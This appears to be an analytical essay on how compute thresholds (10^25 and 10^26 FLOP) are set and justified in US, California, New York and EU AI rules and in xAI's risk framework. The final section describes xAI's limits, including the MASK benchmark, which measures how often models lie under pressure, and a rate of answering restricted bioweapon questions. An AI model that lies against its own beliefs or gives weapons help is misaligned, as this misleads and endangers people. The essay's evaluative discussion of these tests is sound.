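The official justified the line by its position relative to existing models and did not estimate where danger starts. This is reasonable for a reporting rule, because the government most needs to hear about models that nobody has tested yet. It is less clear why the line had to exclude the models of 2023. Reporting is a light duty, and under the cost-of-error rule light duties justify a low cutoff. Heim and Koessler agree that stricter requirements should, other things being equal, go with higher cutoffs. Yet the EU attached heavier duties to a cutoff ten times lower.

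The order also covered computing clusters in a single data centre that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds (11.6 days) at full speed, or in 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. A cluster that could train a covered model in about a month would therefore be reportable, though the order doesn't give this as the reason for either threshold.

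### Counting the operations

The 10^26 line is a total number of calculations, not a speed. A 2024 Associated Press story published by KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, mistakenly describes it as 100 septillion calculations each second, which is a million times the speed of the clusters that the order covered.

There are two usual ways to estimate the total. One uses the design of the model:

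training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. This total of about six operations per parameter per token leaves out some smaller terms. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

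Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU cutoff but 38% of the US cutoff. To reach 10^26, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler value this method because a cloud provider can use it to check a developer's figure without seeing the model or its data. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they think the exact details aren't critical because the compute used in leading training runs grows so fast.

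A harder question is which training to count. Developers first train a model in one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine it with further training. Heim and Koessler would count only the first run. In 2024, when they wrote, later training usually used about 1% as much compute, and the highest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Developers also refine the same model many times, so under a rule that counted everything, they would have to keep re-measuring. But Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that refinements and added tools can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The count could therefore stay almost the same while the model became much more capable.

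### What the line costs

In March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* how much it would cost to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations and the European threshold of 10^25. Clark starts with an Nvidia H100 chip that performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at low numerical precision, and assumes that developers get 40% of that speed in practice, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, reaching 10^26 takes 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark adds 50% for crashes and mistakes, bringing the total to about $104 million. The same method gives about $10.4 million for 10^25.

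These prices depend heavily on the assumptions. With older A100 chips, Clark gets $119 million before adding anything for mistakes. Heim and Koessler, who assume H100s at $1.80 an hour and count only the final run, get $70 million. An H100 runs about half as fast with more precise 16-bit numbers, which would double Clark's estimate to about $208 million. The executive order counted every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who moves to less precise arithmetic can cross the line for half the money, although the resulting model need not be any more dangerous.

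Clark's conversion also suggests how many companies each line would affect. By early 2024, probably very few had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. The tenfold difference in operations determined whether a rule would cover a handful of very rich companies or a good part of the industry.

### The lower line for biology

The biological line is a thousand times lower, so on Clark's assumptions reaching it would cost about $104,000. A hundred H100s could reach it in about two weeks, which is feasible for many university laboratories.

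The order doesn't explain this number either. An outside expert who didn't help draft the order gave a plausible reason in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca. The witness said that a model trained on biological sequences needs less compute to learn how to make a bioweapon. This supports a lower threshold for biological models, but it doesn't show that the threshold should be a thousand times lower.

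Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute cutoff makes sense for biological models. Such a cutoff relies on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more compute. Researchers have established these laws well for general-purpose language models but much less well for specialised tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, where data quality matters more. These tools also need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so a line low enough to cover them would apply to many developers. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that one model had already passed the biological line by July 2024, when no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26.

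The word "primarily" also created a gap. A developer could include many genetic sequences in a general-purpose model's training data and still be subject only to the higher threshold, as long as most of the data was ordinary text. A model below that threshold did not have to be reported, though it might have as much biological knowledge as a specialised one that did.

### From a stopgap to state law

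Commerce never replaced the interim numbers with a final rule. It collected initial responses from major developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's September 2024 note *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. In September 2024, it also proposed quarterly notifications from companies whose training runs or computing clusters exceeded set levels, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

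The 10^26 threshold also appeared in SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for the ability to cause critical harm. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, Wiener wrote that the compute threshold would exclude many models that, on current evidence, couldn't cause critical harm, because developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities.

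This is a better reason than precedent because it is based on test results, but it would have supported a lower cutoff just as well. If the largest tested models had used between 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations, a cutoff at 5 × 10^25 would also have excluded them. Models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 would have been untested but still exempt from the bill.

The $100 million test, meant to spare small developers, roughly matched the compute line at 2024 prices, but the gap between them would have grown. Heim and Koessler report that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At their prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy about 5.7 × 10^26 some four years later. Since a model had to meet both tests, falling prices would have raised the effective cutoff, even though better training methods are a reason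 to lower it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. A year later, however, he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 line and includes compute from later fine-tuning as well as from the original training run.

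SB 53 replaces the cost test with a revenue test. Every developer of a model above the compute line must publish basic information when it releases the model and must report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they applied it. Revenue is a fair measure of who can afford this work, but it doesn't track danger well, because a start-up with billions from investors and little revenue could train one of the most capable models and still have only the lighter duties.

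New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The version the legislature had passed used thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. The amendments brought the act close to SB 53, with the same compute and $500 million revenue thresholds.

Neither statute derives 10^26 from an estimate of danger, so the most likely explanation for the figure is precedent. The earlier reasons for it had weakened by September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. If the compute used to train leading models grew fourfold a year from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 in March 2023, it would have reached about 6 × 10^26 by the signing and would be more than 30 times the cutoff by the end of 2026. The White House set the cutoff just above the leading models of the time, but at that growth rate it would now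 be well below the leading models.

10^26 may still be a reasonable choice. A threshold below the leading models is less likely to miss models that should be covered, and developers benefit when two large states use the same number, though a shared threshold of 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 would give them the same benefit. The figure was first chosen to decide which future models to watch. The states now use it to decide which existing models to regulate, without any public argument for that use.

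The 10^26 line also became harder to change. The executive order let the Commerce Department revise its number, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute line from 2027. Under SB 53, California's technology department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to make them. The Canadian committee's witness had advised leaving the number to regulators because it would soon be out of date. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned in a commentary that California would probably leave out any way to update the line unless somebody championed it. It expected that a fixed line would, by default, end up covering large systems that prove manageable, missing smaller ones that have become dangerous, or both.

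The states now matter more because the federal government has moved away from compute thresholds. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump's June 2026 order directs agencies to use "a classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities to decide which models to cover. A bipartisan draft bill from the same week would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to a note by the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

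### The dispute over compute as a proxy

All of these measures depend on training compute being a good enough indicator of risk to be worth using. Heim and Koessler give the most thorough defence. Compute is known early, and outsiders can verify it. It also rises with the cost of training, so a compute threshold mostly applies to developers who can afford to comply. Compute is hard to manipulate because a developer using a given method can't reduce it without making the model worse, whereas the developer might lower a model's benchmark score without losing much real ability.

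Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute reduces a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, which tend to bring greater risk. Each link is imperfect, and the errors add up. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, for example, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

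Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, thinks compute cutoffs are too crude. In a July 2024 paper that KSL quotes, she found "no clear scientific support" for using such measures as a proxy for risk and called the cutoffs, as governments were using them, shortsighted and likely to fail. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* similarly argues that better data, better optimisation and new model designs can all increase capability without more compute, and that the harm a model does depends on where people use it and how carefully its developer made it safe. Cohere sells AI models and has a commercial interest in the rules, but these are factual points, and Heim and Koessler accept most of them.

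Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker mainly about what the cutoff is for. They want it to work only as a first filter. Models above the line would be examined more closely, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full risk assessment. They complain that Hooker overlooks this role and misdescribes the existing laws. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends compute as an initial measure, while listing the same weaknesses that Cohere does.

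This reply works well against false inclusion. In a podcast that KSL quotes, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took 10^26 operations. Under a reporting rule, the developer would file some reports and continue its work. But the reply does little about false exclusion. A filter selects only models above the threshold for a second look, so a small and dangerous model would never get one. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose serious risks and say that other regulation would deal with part of the problem.

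Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* has a stronger answer to the worry about small models. Small models sometimes outperform larger ones, but the leading language models have consistently been among those trained with the most compute. A new dangerous ability will therefore probably appear first in a very large model, and the government can use a compute threshold to decide where to look for it. It could then warn others before smaller developers catch up.

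How long that warning lasts depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that first appears at 10^26 operations would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The first filter would have caught the earliest model with that ability, but new ones could all fall far below the line and be missed. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told the Associated Press in 2024 that this was already starting to happen, because developers were doing more with smaller models.

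This makes Hooker's objection stronger against some uses of the number than others. A line that moves with the leading models can give early warning even if compute is only loosely related to risk. A line fixed in statute gradually stops giving that warning, and defending it then requires the much more doubtful assumption that models below it are safe.

### Compute spent after training

A newer problem is that the training count leaves out the computation done when people use a model. This computation can be large for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so the Llama model above needs about 4 × 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it would need about 100 times as many. The user might get a much better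 answer, but the model's training compute would still be 3.8 × 10^25.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that none of the EU's cutoff, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice addresses this kind of compute. Users can also improve results by asking for many answers and keeping the best, or by giving a model tools and a memory for long tasks. Ansari describes a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that does more computation during use.

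That example is an illustration, not a measurement, and it conflicts with Heim and Koessler's 2024 view. They thought that improvements after training would probably not let a model match rivals trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some improvements work better on larger models. They suggested that regulators could allow for future improvements with a safety margin of about a factor of ten. If the gap can reach a factor of 100, that margin would be too small, and a line at 10^26 would miss models with the abilities it was meant to catch.

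Ansari goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks nothing else matters, but a cutoff needs only a useful correlation. If every developer applied the same reasoning techniques, all models would improve, but those with more training compute might still be more capable than the rest. Models trained with a given number of operations would become more dangerous, which is an argument for lowering the line or revising it often. Ansari still sees training compute as a useful first screen.

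If regulators also counted compute during use, they would lose much of what made training compute attractive as a measure. A training run is one large project that a developer plans in advance, while use consists of enormous numbers of small requests from many customers, which a regulator can't add up before release. Ansari considers having cloud companies monitor these requests, as some researchers have proposed for training, but notes that tracking individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording a training run does. People can also run small models on their own computers, where no cloud company would see the requests.

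## The 10^25 line in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also uses training compute, but its cutoff of 10^25 FLOP is ten times lower than the 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. SB 53 covers general-purpose models above its cutoff regardless of their capabilities. Passing the EU cutoff creates a rebuttable presumption, which means the model goes into the stricter tier automatically but its developer can try to show that it doesn't belong there.

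### A fixed number for a moving standard

Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) sets up a tier for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs in it if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

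The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission does not interpret this as a fixed level of ability. The legal standard therefore rises as models improve, while the 10^25 cutoff stays the same until someone changes it. This mismatch causes most of the problems with the EU cutoff.

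All developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission, developers in the stricter tier must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but only for models below the line. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

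A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers set compute aside well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep checking it during training and after release.

### How a model can leave the tier or enter it from below

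A developer that wants to contest the classification sends its arguments with the notification. It can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced models, using benchmark results or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one at 10^26.

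A developer can't leave the tier by pointing to safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission regards the underlying risk as still present and the safeguards as part of what the tier requires. This seems sensible, since otherwise a developer could use its safeguards to escape the duty to keep checking that they work.

The duties continue while the Commission considers a developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only on the day it informs the developer, so even a small company with a good case has to start complying. The developer must also notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

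The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers. The annex also has its own numeric cutoff. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

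Designation addresses a weakness of the American statutes, under which a small but dangerous model is never reconsidered, but it depends on somebody noticing the model. In principle, a model as capable as the best ones belongs in the tier even without a designation, because its capabilities alone satisfy Article 51. But until the Commission adopts other indicators, only compute triggers the duty to notify, so a developer below the compute threshold has no filing process that would bring such a model to the Commission's attention.

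### How the number emerged

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how people use them. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, states that the Act "initially" sets the threshold at 10^25 to capture the most advanced models. The later version leaves out "initially". Both versions allow for updates, which according to the later one could mean a new value or additional thresholds. Neither the questions and answers nor the Commission's guidelines explain who proposed 10^25 or which other values the negotiators considered.

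This reason, like the one a US official gave for 10^26, is based on existing models, but the White House put its line just above the leading models of 2023, while the EU put its line just below them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra about 5 × 10^25, and Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection AI, 10^25. The companies had announced all three models by the time the negotiators agreed, and 10^25 was the highest power of ten that would have covered any of them.

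That reconstruction is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the line is at exactly 10^25. A line at 2 × 10^25 would still have caught GPT-4 and Gemini. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, justify using compute because it helps identify high-impact capabilities, which would support either number. Neither the recitals nor the Commission's answers connect 10^25 with an estimate of when a model becomes dangerous.

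The Commission also cites an estimate that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, more than the $10.4 million that Jack Clark calculated for 10^25. A well-funded start-up could afford either amount.

### Two more cutoffs in the 2025 guidelines

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They add two compute cutoffs to the one in Article 51.

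One compute cutoff helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Act's definition refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks, which a developer can't easily check. The Commission therefore uses as an indicator that the model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

The 10^23 figure has a clearer derivation than 10^25. A recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data are general enough to count as general-purpose. The Commission calculated the training compute of eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, with a median of about 1.6 × 10^23. It had proposed a lower value in its public consultation, but raised it after deciding that several examples below 10^23, which universities and non-profits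 had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

Even so, the eight models don't fit a single "billion-parameter" level very well. The model with the most parameters used the least compute, and the one with the fewest used nearly twice as much because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion. The data would have supported a cutoff of 2 × 10^23 about as well. The exact value matters less here than at 10^25 because the Commission treats 10^23 as a guide. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even below 10^23.

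Under the other new cutoff, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the legal provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk tier.

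The Commission gives a good reason for using a fraction. Training a large model on a given amount of extra data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed compute threshold would be stricter for people who modify large models. The Commission also expects a modification of this size to change the risks in ways the original developer couldn't have foreseen. It doesn't explain why the fraction is a third rather than a fifth or a half.

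Few companies come near it. Heim and Koessler reported a figure of 14% for one model's later training, and even that was unusually high. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In its coverage of the draft guidelines, Out-Law News, the law firm Pinsent Masons's news service, reported that the Office knew of no existing modification that would make a company the provider of a systemic-risk model. The Commission calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

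The rule seems to leave a gap just under the 10^25 line. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original training, so the second company wouldn't normally become the provider. If the first company had done the extra training itself, the model would have crossed the line. The Commission could still designate the modified model if it found out about it.

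### What developers have to count

Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, but the European Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some notable exceptions.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
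| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns from |

Under the general rule, for example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it couldn't have picked the best 10 without generating the rest.

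The exception for distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one, is harder to reconcile with the rule. Suppose Meta's 405-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of private training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens that include this text, which takes another 7 × 10^23. The small model's total is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15% of the cutoff. This total excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model, although some of the small model's ability comes from that training. A practical argument for the exception is that counting the larger model's training compute would put every model distilled from it in the strict tier, however weak.

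Developers may estimate total compute from their chips or from the model's design, and they count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The true total must, in the developer's "best judgement", be within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore meet this standard even if it used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the line.

### How many models the line catches

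Epoch AI looked for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by searching recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular open models. By about mid-2025 it had found 33. It thought another 22 were probably below the line but couldn't rule them out.

These figures are rougher than the ones developers give the Commission. Where a company had published a model's size and training data, or enough about its hardware, Epoch AI could calculate the compute. For many of the others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute was known. When it tested this method on such models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that it puts at 1.6 × 10^25 could easily be below the line. For eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI gave no number and relied on the model's quality and the developer's resources.

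The count has probably grown considerably since then. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast it to the end of 2028. To project how much compute the world will devote to AI, they combine two annual growth rates, 3.4-fold from one source and 6.3-fold from the historical trend in training. They give the lower rate three times the weight, which yields growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of the compute goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

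The last step divides this training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. That share came to 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for two models of Gemini's size or 24 at a tenth of that size. Kumar and Manning assume that the split between size classes will stay similar, and they draw models at random from each class until its share of compute is used up. They repeat this under different assumptions, including varying the largest run's share of all training compute from 5% to 50%.

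Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then estimates how many notable models will be released each year and how their training compute will compare with that of the largest run. The published forecasts focus on 10^26 FLOP, the US threshold.

| Forecast | Line | By | Median | Range |
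|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario. The two forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch AI's median grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would be about 120 at the start of 2029, above Kumar and Manning's 81 but within their range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both forecasts rely on the same Epoch AI database, which covers only models that are notable in some way. Both therefore probably undercount models far behind the leaders.

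The number of models with duties under the Act will also differ from these totals. Some companies offer their models only outside the EU, for example in China, and developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Kumar and Manning point out that companies that modify existing models could add to the number, but the Commission's one-third rule, published after their paper, should keep that addition small for now.

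### Does it single out the most advanced models?

The claim held in December 2023 but was already hard to defend by mid-2025. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gave a compute figure, the largest was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the cutoff. Only five others were within a factor of ten of Grok-3, and nine used less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Part of this spread arises because Epoch AI's list is cumulative and still includes GPT-4 from March 2023. But some new models also used far less compute than the leaders. Two months after Grok-3 came out, Huawei published Pangu Ultra, which used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in training, roughly a fortieth as much as Grok-3. Both are above the line, so the law presumes that both match the most advanced models.

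The Commission said in its answers that models above the 10^25 line come from "a handful of companies". Epoch AI lists 33 such models from twelve developers, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that the line will become even less selective, because they expect the number of models above it to grow faster every year. They also forecast how many new models will fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and their median is only 14 to 16 a year through 2028. A line that moved with the largest training run would therefore give a regulator who wants to watch the most advanced models a fairly stable caseload, instead of the steadily growing one that the fixed line produces.

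The line can also miss leading models, though the evidence for this is thinner. Epoch AI found no image generator that it believed was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, even among those near the top of the leaderboards. This may not matter much, because image generators aren't the main concern in discussions of biological weapons or loss of control.

A defender of the cutoff could reply that it only creates a presumption, which developers of weaker models can rebut. This works if there are few such developers. The Act allows a model out of the tier only "exceptionally", and each case requires evidence from the developer and a reasoned decision from the Commission. If most models above the line are well behind the leading ones, exemptions become routine and the Commission ends up judging models one at a time, which the numeric cutoff was supposed to avoid.

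### The dispute over raising it

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission itself describes this as an obligation. It can do so through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. That makes the EU threshold easier to change than California's, where the legislature has to act, but the Commission still decides when a change is necessary.

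In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany pushed for a higher cutoff to reduce the burden on their own companies. The only European developer on Epoch AI's list is the French company Mistral, whose two models had used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Doubling the cutoff would have put one of them below it, and raising it to 3 × 10^25 would have put both below it. At 10^26, only two of the 25 models with numerical estimates, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, would have remained above the cutoff.

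Support for a revision also came from people with no obvious interest in lighter rules. Bertuzzi names Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, among the experts who wanted to revise the threshold and add a rebuttal mechanism. Since the Act already lets developers rebut the presumption, they presumably had a stronger or clearer procedure in mind. Combining the two changes makes sense if the aim is for the AI Office's staff to spend their limited time on models like Grok-3 rather than models like Pangu Ultra.

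Whether a higher line would also be safe depends on what "systemic risk" means. If it means risk from whichever models are ahead of the rest, the line has to rise with them. But a model's ability to help someone make a weapon doesn't shrink when a rival releases a better one. Improved training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, a developer using 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 could match a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2023, more than ten times what GPT-4 took. A line at 10^26 would then exempt models considerably more capable than those the negotiators wanted to catch in 2023.

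People who favour a higher line can reply that GPT-4 turned out not to be very dangerous, so the original line was too cautious. They can also reply that society has learned to cope with models of that kind, and the Commission mentions such "societal adaptation" as one reason the set of covered models may change. Both arguments are reasonable. Counting models can't settle them, because they depend on how dangerous the models are and how prepared society is, but it does show that the line no longer does what the Commission says it is for.

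Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify changing the 10^25 line. More efficient hardware makes computation cheaper and lets the leading developers train larger models, which is a reason to raise the line, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

The Commission has moved slowly. In July 2025 it planned to brief the member states on the threshold at a meeting on 18 September, and it preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave the criteria for systemic risk lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on MLex's account of the note. If those criteria would have supplied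 other indicators of high-impact capabilities, delaying them makes classification depend more on compute.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The article predicted that tens of models would pass the line in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's median implies a slower rise, averaging about 36 new models a year from April 2025 to the end of 2028.

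In May 2026, the European Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* still described the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review". Parliament and the Council adopted amendments to the Act that month, mainly to deal with missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Developers were preparing for enforcement without knowing whether the threshold would change. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

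## Fixed test scores in company safety policies

Governments set the compute cutoffs, but some AI companies have set cutoffs for their own models based on test results. Most describe these cutoffs in words, for example as the point where a model would give someone serious help with a biological weapon. xAI, which makes the Grok models, instead wrote two percentages into its policy and dropped them within a year.

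### xAI's two limits

xAI (2025) published a draft of its Risk Management Framework in February and promised an update within three months. The finished version from xAI (2025) came out on 20 August. By then Grok 4 had been available for over a month without the usual safety report, as Nolan noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

xAI's framework sets one numeric cutoff for each of two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI wrote the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and mixed them with harmless ones. For loss of control, a model must have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark. Inspect Evals' *MASK* describes the benchmark as testing whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure to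 lie.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains how MASK works. For each of 1,000 questions, testers put the model in a situation where a lie would be useful. It might, for instance, have to write a press statement for a company that wants to deny a fault. Testers then ask about the same fact in a separate, neutral setting to find out what the model "believes". If its neutral answers agree with each other and its answer under pressure contradicts them, the answer counts as a lie.

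The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies, including questions where it has no consistent belief to contradict. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of the 1,000 questions and lies on 430 of those. Its dishonesty rate is 43%, which is within xAI's limit, but it lied on 54% of the questions where the test could detect a lie.

xAI calls both limits "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", which implies that it won't release a model that exceeds them. But the framework doesn't set out what happens after a failed test. Its last section also allows for releases whose expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, such as giving a model with strong hacking skills to trusted defenders.

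### No reason for 5% or 50%

xAI doesn't explain either number. A revision four months later suggests that it hadn't derived them from an estimate of harm. In December, xAI (2025) rewrote the framework to comply with California's SB 53. The August version had focused on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The December version adopted the law's definition of catastrophe, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or the same amount of damage. The bar for a catastrophe had fallen, but both percentages stayed the same.

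Whether a 5% limit is strict depends on how an attacker would use the answers. The August framework refers to five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. If an attacker needed one restricted answer at each step and could ask only once, with a 5% chance each time, the chance of getting all five would be about one in 3.2 million. If the attacker could reword each question 20 times, with an independent 5% chance on every attempt, the chance would be about 11%. Real attempts aren't independent, so neither figure is a forecast, but together they show that the same limit can be very safe or rather unsafe. xAI would have to say which situation it had in mind.

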